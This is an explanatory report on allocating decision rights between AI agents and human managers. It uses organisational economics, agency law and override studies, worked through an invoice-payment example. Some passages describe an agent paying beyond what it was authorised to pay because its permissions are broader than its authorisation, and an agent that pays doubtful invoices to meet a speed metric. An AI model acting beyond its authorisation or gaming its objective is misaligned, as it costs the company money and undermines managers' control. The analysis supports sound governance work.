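# Allocating decision rights and escalation triggers between AI agents and human managers

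## Decision rights, and what it means for an AI agent to act, defer or escalate

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a language model, to choose actions, such as sending a message, changing a record or moving money, and carry them out through other software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes agents as systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". The definition in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) centers on the model making its decisions while it runs. A person can learn what a conventional payment program will do by reading the rules somebody wrote for it beforehand, whereas an agent doesn't choose what to do in a particular case until it meets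 that case.

This creates a management problem because the agent takes the action, but a person or a firm answers for it. In *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), the law firm Baker McKenzie expects American courts and regulators to look generally to the people and companies behind an agent, though it counts this among the questions they have yet to work through. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Other defences, such as evidence about causation or someone else's fault, remain open. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's similar argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and held the airline liable for what the chatbot had told a customer about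 bereavement fares. More than one firm may have to answer. Frankfurt Kurnit also describe a Californian case, *Mobley v. Workday*, in which the court let discrimination claims proceed against the vendor of an applicant-screening tool as well.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that in law, the word "agent" connotes a person's capacity to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. Economists use the word for anyone who decides on someone else's behalf. An AI agent may do work that resembles both, but calling it an agent does not make it one in the legal sense.

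Firms have always let employees make decisions for which the firm then answers. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that professional norms, supervision and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation make this tolerable. An employee who has the ability and formal permission to do something may still hold back or ask first if the circumstances look odd. A firm cannot assume the same restraint from software that has no career to lose, so it needs to write down much of what an experienced clerk would leave unsaid.

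### The invoice example

Suppose an AI agent handles the 10,000 supplier invoices a company receives each month. It checks each invoice against the purchase order and the delivery record, then pays it, refuses it or passes it on. The accounts manager can review any invoice at a cost of $20 in staff time, so reviewing them all would cost $200,000 a month. A wrong payment, such as a duplicate or a transfer to a fraudster's account, costs the company $2,000, as much as a hundred reviews.

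### Rights, control and knowledge

*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action". Holding one requires both parts. If the agent's choice to pay an invoice sends the money, the agent holds the decision right. If its choice produces only a recommendation, which the manager is free to ignore, the manager holds it. "Right" here means that the decision will take effect, and has no moral content.

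Someone can hold a decision right without owning it. Jensen and Meckling write that a corporation in principle vests all its decision rights in the board and the chief executive's office, which distribute them according to rules. The people who receive these rights normally cannot sell them. A machine operator, for example, may run the machine but may not sell it and keep the proceeds. Likewise, someone in the company gave the agent its right to pay invoices, and the company can revoke that right.

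Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, including the right to overrule. Real authority is effective control over what happens, whoever holds the formal right. Aghion and Tirole (1997) draw this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which opens with a chain of command in which shareholders have little control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions send up. The same thing can happen at the invoice company, where the accounts manager must approve every payment above $5,000. The manager opens a list of 200 such invoices that the agent has marked for payment, has no time to look at the documents behind them, and approves them all. The manager has formal authority over all 200 and could stop any of them, but the agent has real authority. Approving a proposal without the information needed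 to judge it is rubber-stamping, and in Aghion and Tirole's model it can be the best that a poorly informed superior can do.

When the manager lacks the information, it is often because it is specific knowledge, meaning knowledge that is hard to pass to someone else in a form they can act on. Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as passed on only if the recipient understands it well enough to use it, so buying a physics textbook does not count as acquiring the physics. An invoice's amount and due date are easy to pass on. The warehouse supervisor's knowledge that one supplier always ships in two lots, so that a full invoice after half a delivery is nothing to worry about, is harder to pass on than it seems. It would fit in a sentence, but somebody would have to know in advance that it would matter. Otherwise the supervisor would have to write down everything there is to know about every supplier,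 most of which would never be used.

The agent can have specific knowledge too. After comparing many thousands of invoices, it may detect a combination of faint irregularities that it cannot explain in a way the manager could check in a few minutes. Jensen and Meckling argue for moving decisions towards whoever has such knowledge, and their argument applies, at least on its face, to software as well as staff.

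### Acting, deferring and escalating

An agent acts when it carries out its own choice without asking a human about the case. For example, it acts when it pays a $640 packaging invoice that matches the order and the delivery note. It also acts when it rejects an invoice as a duplicate and informs the supplier. Both are uses of a decision right, and a mistaken refusal does harm too.

An AI agent defers when it follows a manager's existing decision or instruction even if its own estimate differs. For example, a purchasing manager has told the agent to pay a haulier's fuel surcharge until the end of the year. The agent reads the contract and estimates that the surcharge is higher than the contract allows, but still pays it.

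An agent escalates when it pauses and passes the case to a person who has the right to decide it. For example, if an invoice from a long-standing supplier arrives with new bank details, the agent holds the payment, sends the accounts manager the invoice and the old details, and waits for a decision.

Deferring and escalating are easy to confuse because both leave the choice with a manager. An agent that defers relies on an existing decision and takes up nobody's time, while an agent that escalates asks for a new decision, which costs $20 and causes some delay. However, the manager who approved the surcharge may never have read the clause that limits it, and an agent that simply defers will not point it out.

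A standing limit such as "Pay any matched invoice under $1,000" defines which invoices the agent may decide, and the agent acts within that limit. This differs from an instruction such as "Pay the surcharge," which specifies the decision itself.

To escalate, the agent must also ask someone who has the right to make the decision. E-mailing the supplier to confirm the new bank details is not an escalation, because the supplier has no right to decide whether the company pays. If a fraudster sent the invoice, that person may well answer the e-mail. Asking a colleague who cannot approve payments is likewise only a request for information.

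An escalation trigger is a stated condition that obliges the agent to escalate, such as a change of bank details. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, lists several for an agent that answers customers' billing questions, including a missing ledger match, contradictory records, a sign of fraud, a repeated complaint and low confidence. Ordinary software can check whether a ledger entry exists, but a low-confidence trigger works only as well as the agent's estimate of its own reliability. A missed escalation occurs when the agent acts on a case it should have escalated, even if the payment turns out to be right.

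### The four steps of a decision

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided decisions into four steps, which lets us ask who handles each step of a decision about an invoice. They wanted to explain how large corporations, professional partnerships and nonprofits survive when the people who run them do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions. The table applies the four steps to one invoice, for $1,850 of packaging.

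| Step | Meaning | For this invoice | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Generating a proposal | Match the invoice to the order and delivery, and propose payment | The agent or a clerk |
| Ratification | Choosing which proposals go ahead | Approve the $1,850 | The accounts manager, the agent itself or a second agent |
| Implementation | Carrying out the ratified decision | Instruct the bank | The agent or the treasury team |
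| Monitoring | Measuring how well the deciders perform, and rewarding them accordingly | Check paid invoices for errors and adjust what the agent may do | The accounts manager or an internal auditor |

The same people usually initiate and implement decisions, so Fama and Jensen group these two steps as decision management. They group ratification and monitoring as decision control.

These steps describe more exactly what the agent does in each case. When it acts, it initiates, ratifies and implements the decision, leaving only monitoring to other people. When it escalates, it initiates the decision and hands ratification to the manager, who may well hand implementation back. When it defers, a manager has already ratified the payment, perhaps without this invoice in mind.

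Fama and Jensen hypothesise that where decision managers do not bear a major share of the gains and losses, the organisations that survive separate the management of decisions from their control. In these organisations, no individual has exclusive power to both manage and control the same decision, although one person may manage some decisions and control others. Fama and Jensen find the same idea in auditors' advice that whoever bills customers should not receive or record their payments. The same caution applies to paying suppliers, since someone who can both propose and approve a payment can pay an invented supplier.

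They allow an exception for small firms, where one or two people may hold the relevant knowledge and it is then efficient to let them both manage and control decisions. Such firms limit the danger by making those people the owners, who pay for their own mistakes. An AI agent has no stake in the company and loses no money when it makes a $2,000 error, so this remedy is not available, and the case for keeping at least one control step from the agent is strong. The argument leaves open which step that should be. A manager could ratify each payment beforehand, or monitor the results after the agent has ratified it.

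Fama and Jensen's argument for separation fits AI agents imperfectly because it addresses opportunism, in which managers enrich themselves at the owners' expense. An agent that misreads a smudged figure on an invoice has only made a mistake. Separation can still catch that mistake if the second party is likely to read the invoice differently, but a second agent built on the same model might misread the same figure.

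### Ability, permission and authorisation

"Capability is not authority," Holmström writes. A system may be able to produce a useful output that the organisation is not prepared to let change anything. Software permissions are separate from both capability and authority. The invoice agent's capability is what it can do competently, such as reading a scanned invoice and spotting a duplicate. Its permissions are what the accounting system will let its user account do. Its authorisation is what the company has decided it may do, and on what conditions.

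Authors use different terms for the same contrast between what a system makes possible and what somebody has allowed. Holmström calls the technical access that makes authority possible "permissioning". Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, use "tool availability" for what an agent can technically invoke and "permission" for a unit of policy that allows a specific operation. They also distinguish a grant, which delegates part of a user's authority for a task, from an approval, in which a person explicitly confirms one sensitive operation or a wider grant.

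What the software lets an agent do, what the company has authorised it to do and what it can do well can easily differ. Suppose the IT department sets up the agent by copying a senior clerk's user profile, which can pay any supplier up to $50,000 and edit bank details. The company has authorised the agent only to pay matched invoices under $5,000 to accounts already on file. Nothing in the software stops it from paying $30,000 to a new account, and a successful payment in the log is not evidence that anyone authorised it. The reverse mismatch is a nuisance rather than a danger. If the finance director authorises the agent to pay freight invoices but nobody gives it access to the freight ledger, the invoices go unpaid. The company may also authorise the agent to do something it cannot do well, such as approving construction claims that depend on judging how much of a building is finished.

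The standard safeguard against excess permission is least privilege, the principle that a user or program should have only the access its task requires. It is hard to apply to agents because they choose how to reach a goal. Booth and colleagues' open questions include how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, and how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, concludes that permission systems should distinguish the actions open to an agent from the request its user made.

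Permission for one operation does not extend to related operations. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a document that an agent may read but not forward. Similarly, the invoice agent has to read suppliers' bank details to pay them, but that does not justify letting it change those details. Permission can also change between approval and execution. Shajari describes a trading order that passes its checks and joins a queue, but the agent's trading limit shrinks before the order goes out. The same fault could occur if the invoice agent schedules a supplier payment on Friday for release on Tuesday, the manager withdraws the authorisation on Monday, and nothing checks it again before release.

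Authorisation can change without anyone deciding to change it. Holmström warns that authority often shifts through interface design. For example, if an agent drafts replies for staff to send and somebody adds a one-click send button, the draft almost becomes the decision. An "approve all" button on the accounts manager's list of invoices would have the same effect.

Permissions are settings that someone can look up, but the limits of an authorisation may not be written down. The law of agency has long dealt with this problem among people. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes implied authority, which covers what an agent reasonably understands the task to require beyond the principal's explicit instructions. A clerk told only to "pay suppliers on time" will probably assume that this includes paying the bank's transfer fee but not agreeing to a new price. The company has less reason to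 expect an AI agent to draw the line in the same place.

Outsiders may have a different view of where an agent's authority ends. *Law at the Speed of AI* sets out the doctrine of ostensible authority, under which a principal can be bound by an agent's acts without having granted it any authority, if the principal's words or conduct led a third party reasonably to believe that the agent had it. If a company lets its software agree payment dates with suppliers for a year, against its own internal rules, a supplier could argue that the software had ostensible authority to do so.

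## Giving the decision to whoever has the relevant knowledge

To have a decision made by someone with the relevant knowledge, a company can send the knowledge to whoever holds the decision right, or give the right to whoever already has the knowledge. When Jensen and Meckling wrote in 1992, designers of management information systems had worked hard on moving knowledge, but economists and management scholars had paid little attention to moving decision rights. At the invoice company, the warehouse supervisor could write the finance director a note about every disputed delivery, or the director could let the supervisor decide whether to pay.

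In a market, decision rights tend to reach the people with the relevant knowledge without anyone arranging it. For example, a trader who knows of a half-empty freighter and a cargo to put in it will pay more for the space than someone who knows of neither. Employees cannot trade their decision rights, so somebody in charge of the firm has to assign them. That person also has to find a substitute for the profit motive, which gives traders a reason to use their rights carefully.

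### The two costs

For Jensen and Meckling, the best holder of a decision right is the one with the lowest total of two costs. The cost of poor information is what the holder spends on finding things out, plus the losses from bad decisions made because finding out more would have cost too much. The cost of inconsistent objectives arises because the holder's goals differ from the firm's, and it includes spending on checks and incentives as well as the losses they fail to prevent.

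They graph this for a simple hierarchy. Let d be the number of levels between the chief executive and whoever holds the decision right, I(d) the cost of poor information and O(d) the cost of inconsistent objectives. At the top, O is zero, assuming chief executives have no conflict of interest with themselves, but I is high because they know little about any particular machine or customer. As the right moves down, I falls until the right reaches the people with the relevant knowledge, while O rises at an increasing rate. The total cost is lowest where one more step down would save as much in poor information as it would add in inconsistent objectives, or −I′(d) = O′(d). Both costs are normally above zero at that point, so even a firm that has assigned a right as well as it can will make some mistakes of both kinds. A single wrong payment by an agent therefore does not prove that the company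 was wrong to let the agent decide.

An AI agent has no natural place on this ladder, so it is easier to treat the agent as one more candidate and compare total costs. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 monthly invoices don't match the delivery record, and the company must choose who settles them. The monthly costs below are illustrative.

| Possible holder | Time or computing | Errors from missing information | Checks and losses from different objectives | Total |
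|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | $30,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Warehouse supervisor | $10,000 | $10,000 | $13,000 | $33,000 |
| AI agent | $1,000 | $24,000 | $16,000 | $41,000 |

The director spends $60 worth of time on each invoice but never sees the loading bay, and so gets ten wrong. Each error costs $2,000. The supervisor spends only $20 worth of time on each invoice and gets five wrong. But the supervisor also wants the goods to keep coming, and finds it awkward to withhold money from suppliers whose drivers turn up every week. This leads to four more wrong payments, and would lead to more if the company didn't spend $5,000 on audits. The agent costs $2 an invoice to run. It makes 12 errors because it lacks the supervisor's unwritten knowledge, and five more because its instructions put too much weight on clearing invoices quickly. Testing and monitoring it cost another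 $6,000.

On these figures, the supervisor should decide. Suppose the company pays $3,000 a month to keep a file of suppliers' habits, such as who ships in two lots, and the agent's errors from missing information fall from 12 to four. The agent's total cost drops to $28,000, so the agent should decide instead. The file would help the director too, but the director's time alone would still cost $30,000. The agent's total is only $5,000 below the supervisor's, so three more wrong payments a month would make the supervisor the better choice again.

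A small-business lender in China's Zhejiang Province moved the right to decide on loans from its officers to an AI system, and later moved it back. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how loan officers assessed applications from 2016 to 2020, the AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and officers have since made the final decision on the AI's recommendations. Regulators had capped the lender's interest rates at 24%, which limited how far the AI could charge risky borrowers more to offset the risk. Competition was also pushing the lender towards a wider range of small businesses, whose prospects depended more on things that databases do not record. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the cost of poor information had risen, making it more expensive to leave the decision to the AI.

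### What is specific knowledge for an agent, and for a manager

Jensen and Meckling attribute the difficulty of transferring knowledge to the human brain's limited capacity to take in, store and process it. An AI agent relaxes some of these limits. It can go through a supplier's entire invoice history in the time a clerk takes to open the file, and the Zhejiang lender's model uses more than 20,000 variables. Much of the knowledge that used to be specific because of its volume is now easy to transfer to software, but transferring it from the software to a manager can be as hard as ever.

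Jensen and Meckling use the term "assembled knowledge" for knowledge that comes from analysing many particular circumstances. To fill one half-empty freighter, you need to know where it is and what it can carry, but to decide whether to start a business filling freighters, you need to know how many sail half-empty and on which routes. An agent that reads every invoice has an obvious advantage in assembling this second kind of knowledge. It might find, for example, that nine apparently unrelated suppliers raised their prices by the same odd percentage in the same week.

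A manager's advantage is more likely to be knowledge of circumstances that nobody has recorded. At the Zhejiang lender, an officer typically meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer may learn that the borrower's family will help with repayments, or that a lawsuit on the borrower's record has an innocent explanation. But the lender requires officers to file their reasons, and a language model could read those reports, even though the lender's existing model was not built around them.

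Managers know things about how their organisation works, including whom people actually consult. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) gives the example of a consumer-goods company that requires a regional commercial director to approve any discount above 10%. The director is new, and the sales teams still take difficult cases to the previous director, who has changed jobs and has no formal authority over prices. Sales and finance calculate the percentage from different starting prices, so they may disagree about whether a discount exceeds 10%. People approve urgent deals by phone or e-mail and afterwards fill in the approval system, which may still list the previous director as the approver. An agent configured from the system's records would therefore follow a process that differs from how staff actually work.

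Shariff constructed this example as an illustration and did not draw it from one company's data. The framework would measure the gap between documented and actual authority by comparing approval logs with e-mails, mapping who corresponds with whom, and interviewing staff, but Shariff had not yet tested this method. The paper also overstates how invisible informal authority is to AI. It argues that agents cannot perceive it at all because nobody has written it down where a system could read it, yet two of the three proposed measurements use records that an agent could also read.

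Knowing whom people consult is not enough to determine who should decide. The previous director may understand the big accounts better than anyone, in which case the company has given the decision right to the wrong person. But the sales teams may also be consulting the previous director only because that director approves their requests.

### Why better technology can move a decision up or down

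Better information technology can favour decisions by headquarters or by the front line, depending on whose knowledge it makes easier to pass on. Jensen and Meckling give an example of each. Mrs. Fields' Cookies built a system that gave its head office detailed and timely information about its shops, and used it to send them daily and even hourly instructions. The department-store chain J.C. Penney installed a satellite television link that let its central buyers in New York show goods to local store managers, who then chose the stock themselves because they knew local tastes.

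AI agents could centralize or decentralize decisions at the invoice company. If an agent summarizes every warehouse's delivery problems so the finance director can read them in five minutes, the director can take back decisions from the supervisors. If it gives each supervisor the treasury department's expertise in payment fraud, the supervisors can settle cases they used to escalate. If the agent can use both kinds of knowledge itself, it becomes a candidate to hold the decision right.

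Technology that makes it cheaper to measure how people use their decision rights also makes it safer to give those rights to people whose objectives differ from the firm's, which favours decentralisation. Regulation tends to favour centralisation, because the office that deals with the regulator accumulates knowledge that the rest of the firm lacks. A company might buy an agent that would make it efficient for supervisors to decide, then find that a new liability law has given its lawyers a reason to keep the decision at headquarters.

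### What takes the place of self-interest

Jensen and Meckling derive the cost of inconsistent objectives from the self-interest of employees. An AI agent does not want a bonus or a quiet life, but the cost remains because, as they point out, choosing how to measure performance is in effect choosing the objective. If a firm judges a factory manager by average cost per unit, for example, the manager will aim for the output that minimises that average, even if the firm needs a different output.

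An agent can produce the same result with no private motive. If the company tells it to minimise the average time to settle an invoice, paying a doubtful one may score better than holding it to ask a question. The inconsistency is between what the company wrote and what it wanted. The model's developer will also have shaped its behaviour in training, perhaps in ways that don't suit accounts payable.

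The people who set up an agent can also bring human interests back into its decisions. Shariff argues that agents move power struggles in organisations to whoever controls an agent's objective and permissions, rather than ending them. Suppose the purchasing department writes the invoice agent's instructions, and the company judges that department by how well it gets on with suppliers. The agent's settings may then reproduce the supervisor's leniency in every disputed invoice, not just those at one warehouse. Shariff relies on an analogy with Max Weber's account of power and offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, and a company can look for it by checking who may edit the instructions.

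When a company reassigns decisions, it also has to change its control system. Brickley, Smith and Zimmerman (2020), in *The Economics of Organizational Architecture*, use cases including the Barings Brothers debacle of the early 1990s to argue that a firm's performance measures and rewards must fit the way it has assigned decision rights. Rewards have no obvious use for an AI agent, so the company spends the money on writing the agent's objective, testing it and monitoring what the agent does. A company can correct a bad instruction to an agent the same day it finds it, whereas changing what a human supervisor cares about may take years.

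### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

Few companies could fill in the cost table above with real numbers. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), offers a rougher method. It sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how much harm a wrong answer would do and how hard it would be to reverse). The briefing draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. Its main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than 50 AI agents in operation in early 2026.

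| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Case at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts, and a human process owner watches for patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within set limits, and people monitor it and handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan or opening a support ticket |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI define the task together, and people judge the output | Producing campaign ideas and content |
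| Strategic | High | High | Executives define the problem and lead the decision, and AI supplies analysis | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

One NZ's practice doesn't fully match the table. Selecting customers counts as routine, and an AI agent has cut the time it takes by 60%, but marketing staff still review its selections before launching a campaign. AI agents also resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app. The company's leaders decided that it must never get a customer's price wrong, and this rule determines which interactions need a person. For the network, 15 agents analyse data and a supervising agent recommends how to manage power, while people weigh reliability against cost and decide.

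A decision can change type as an agent gains freedom. One NZ's marketing teams first had agents draft content, which the teams could correct before anyone else saw it. They are now developing campaigns that agents would run from start to finish, adapting to how customers behave. MIT CISR treats this as a move from exploratory to strategic. One NZ also gives every agent a named business owner who answers for its results. For an agent that reconciles financial records, the owner was the chief financial officer, while a finance leader working inside the AI team built and maintained the agent. This put someone with financial knowledge alongside the people configuring the software and kept formal responsibility with finance.

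Ambiguity in this matrix resembles the problem of specific knowledge, because when the data do not settle a question, something else must. MIT CISR treats ambiguity as a property of the decision, but it also depends on who is assessing the decision. An invoice from the supplier who ships in two lots may be ambiguous to the agent but clear to the supervisor. The matrix also has no dimension for inconsistent objectives, although having a named owner partly addresses them.

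Interviews like these can show how executives describe the division of work, and One NZ's case suggests that a company can run dozens of agents on such a scheme. But this evidence doesn't establish that the scheme produces better decisions than another would. MIT CISR gives no error rates and no comparison with a company that divided the work differently, and the 60% figures concern speed and volume. One NZ also approved material about itself for the researchers' use, and member companies fund the center's work. The matrix is a sensible way to start a discussion about who should decide, but its boundaries still need testing against results.

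### Do managers override because they know better?

The main argument for letting managers overrule an agent is that they know things it doesn't. But a manager may also overrule an agent because they are mistaken or want something the company doesn't, and from the outside these overrides look the same as ones based on private knowledge.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) offers a way to tell whether managers overrule a hiring test because they know more or because they are biased. In its model, a manager who hires a candidate gets a payoff of (1 − k)a + kb, where a is the candidate's value to the firm, b is anything else the manager likes about the candidate, and k, between 0 and 1, is the manager's bias, which can stand for favouritism or honest overconfidence. The manager also learns something about a from the interview. Better private information and greater bias both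 lead a manager to overrule the test more often, so the number of exceptions alone is weak evidence of either. The quality of the workers hired is better evidence, because if managers make exceptions only when they know more, those who make many should end up with better workers.

Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms that introduced a test rating applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Their data covered 445 managers and 91,000 hires made after the test was introduced. Workers hired with the test's help stayed about 25% longer, but managers could make exceptions by hiring lower-rated applicants over higher-rated ones. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired workers who stayed 6% to 7% less time. When managers passed over higher-rated applicants but hired them in a later month, those applicants also tended to stay longer than the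 lower-rated people hired first, although the difference between green and yellow applicants was small and uncertain. The managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity, as their exceptions produced no measurable gain in output per hour.

This is now an old test of a simple tool. Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been second choices, hired after a green applicant turned down the job. The managers did not usually supervise the people they hired, which gave them little chance to learn from their mistakes. In more complex jobs, private knowledge may matter more.

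Bail decisions provide a stricter comparison. In a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, judges see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant who is awaiting trial. Judges who release more defendants tend to see more of them miss court or get arrested again, so *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the paper could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges released.

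A study published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by tossing a coin. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have identified them. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a violent offence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in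 judicial decisions, calls the evidence about the best judges suggestive because the sample contains only 62 judges, of whom about six beat the algorithm.

The Zhejiang lender's officers did better as a group. Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, and estimated an average profit of 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms against 12,109 on the AI's. Even so, the officers made about 43% of the loans less profitable. The average advantage is somewhat doubtful because the officers lent over a quarter more per loan, and the estimate assumes that borrowers would have been equally likely to default on the AI's terms. The sample contained very few actual losses of principal, so it offers little evidence about the risk of larger loans.

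Officers added more value when their notes contained information from the meeting, such as a family's willingness to help. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or when they were working at peak hours. So the same officer can have both knowledge that improves a decision and an interest that makes it worse. In July 2024, the company began explicitly judging officers by the quality of their loans as well as the number. Personal information then became more valuable and conflicts of interest did less damage, much as Jensen and Meckling would expect. But the harm associated with tiredness and distrust of the AI grew despite the better incentives.

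Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested different rights to override an AI system that restocked vending machines in China. The retailer ran more than 59,000 machines, and 553 workers were randomly divided into three groups. One could not change the AI's quantities, another could change them freely, and a third could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine. Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. With the limit, inventory still fell by 1.28% and sales did not suffer, because the workers chose more carefully which products to override. Experienced workers benefited most. The workers evidently knew something useful about their machines, but they also made poor guesses when their discretion was unlimited. Random assignment makes this the firmest evidence here that the form of an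 override right affects results, though mistakes in restocking snacks are less serious than paying a fraudster.

Override records can also mislead a company that uses them to improve its AI. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an AI's recommendation to start a particular drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist. The doctor agrees with the evidence for the drug but doubts his own ability to manage the treatment. If 35 of 50 doctors did this, a system that treated every override as evidence against the recommendation would wrongly learn to stop making it. Another doctor in the example accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought, so her agreement provides little information.

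People can contribute private knowledge without overruling an AI system. *Better Together?* (2025) found in a child-protection field experiment that outcomes improved when workers had access to an algorithm's risk scores, although the workers did not direct more investigations at the children with the highest scores. Instead, they used other information to make better choices on factors the score did not cover. A warehouse supervisor might similarly tell the invoice agent which deliveries are still in transit, without taking over the decision to pay.

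## When a manager approves but the agent in effect decides

Aghion and Tirole's model explains why a sensible superior might rubber-stamp proposals, as the accounts manager did with the list of 200 invoices. It also lets us calculate what the right to overrule is worth to someone who seldom knows enough to use it. Aghion and Tirole wrote about people and call the employee an "agent", but "subordinate" is clearer here because this report also discusses AI agents.

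### The model

A superior hires a subordinate to investigate at least three possible projects, of which they can carry out at most one. A project can be any choice, such as which product to launch or how to settle a dispute with a supplier. Each project gives the superior a profit and the subordinate a private benefit, such as easier work, new skills or a chance to look good. Doing nothing gives both zero. At the start they cannot tell the projects apart, and each knows that at least one is bad enough to make a random pick worse than doing nothing.

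The superior's favourite project would earn her a profit of B, and the subordinate's favourite would give him a benefit of b. She can expect αB if his favourite goes ahead, and he can expect βb if hers does. The congruence parameters α and β are above 0 and at most 1. In a simple version of the model, only two projects are any good, and α is the probability that both people prefer the same one. If α = 0.9, they prefer different projects one time in ten, and in that case the superior earns nothing from the subordinate's favourite.

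Both then investigate. The superior learns all the payoffs with probability E and the subordinate with probability e; otherwise, each learns nothing. They can raise these probabilities by working harder, but the effort required rises ever more steeply as they approach certainty. The person without formal authority then tells the other as much or as little as they like, and the other makes the choice.

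If the superior has formal authority and knows the payoffs, she picks her own favourite project. If she doesn't know them and the subordinate recommends a project, she expects a loss from picking another at random, zero from doing nothing, and αB from approving his proposal, so she approves it. She would approve it even if α were only 0.1, because a tenth of B is better than nothing. In this model, a superior can therefore rubber-stamp proposals without being lazy or trusting the subordinate much.

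This result holds only if the subordinate's favourite project is never worse for the superior than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole give a counterexample in a footnote, where one of the plausible projects would lose the superior money. She can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that his proposal is not the harmful one. Even then, she can't tell which of the remaining projects is best for her, so she approves whichever he proposes.

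This suggests a quick rule for a manager who has no time to judge 200 invoices. She can refuse any invoice that doesn't come with both a matching delivery note and proof that the supplier's bank details haven't changed. The agent still decides among the rest, but the rule screens out some of the most expensive mistakes. The evidence has to be hard information, the model's term for information the recipient can verify, so the manager needs to be able to open the delivery note herself rather than rely on the agent's assurance that it has checked one.

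### What the right to overrule is worth

Suppose the superior has a 10% chance of knowing the payoffs, the subordinate has a 95% chance, and α is 0.9. The table shows what the superior earns in each case, before subtracting the cost of her attention.

| Who knows the payoffs | Probability | With these numbers | She keeps the right | He has the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | eE | 9.5% | B | αB |
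| Only the superior | (1 − e)E | 0.5% | B | B |
| Only the subordinate | e(1 − E) | 85.5% | αB | αB |
| Neither | (1 − e)(1 − E) | 4.5% | 0 | 0 |

When only the superior knows the payoffs, she gets B even if the subordinate has the right to decide, because he would rather follow her suggestion than do nothing. Adding up the columns gives her an expected payoff of EB + (1 − E)eαB if she keeps the right and eαB + (1 − e)EB if he has it. The two arrangements differ only when both people know the payoffs, so with E and e fixed, keeping the right raises her expected payoff by eE(1 − α)B.

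With these numbers, that comes to 0.0095B, less than 1% of the best available payoff. The subordinate's choice prevails in 85.5% of cases, even though the superior could overrule him in all of them. In the simple version with two good projects, they also agree in nine of ten cases where both know the payoffs, so the superior changes the outcome in fewer than one in 100 cases overall.

A superior who never learns the payoffs gets no value from the decision right, however much is at stake. Doubling her chance of learning them doubles the right's value. The right is also worth more when the subordinate is better informed, because a subordinate who knows nothing makes no proposal for her to overrule.

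Suppose that an AI agent proposes settlements for disputed invoices, and that the best settlement saves the company $2,000 compared with leaving the dispute open. The right to overrule the agent is then worth $19 per dispute, while a review costs $20. The review is still worthwhile because in the 0.5% of disputes where only the manager knows the answer, it finds a settlement that would otherwise be missed. That adds $10 per dispute, averaged over all disputes, so the review returns $29 for $20. But if a $20 review gave the manager only a 5% chance of knowing the answer, it would return $14.50, and the company would do better to let the agent decide without her.

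In the full model, E and e depend on how much the superior and subordinate investigate. She investigates until the extra value, (1 − αe)B, equals the extra cost. He does the same, but his extra value is (1 − E)b. The more likely she is to know the payoffs, the more often she will overrule him, and the less he gains from investigating. Giving him the right to decide therefore makes him investigate more and her less. With the numbers above and E still at 0.1, she would recover the lost 0.0095B if his chance of knowing the payoffs rose from 95% to about 96.2%. His extra effort is the main reason Aghion and Tirole give for delegating. They add that firms let employees decide matters such as clothing and hairstyles, which are important to employees and hardly affect profits, because this makes the job more attractive.

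### What gives a subordinate more real authority

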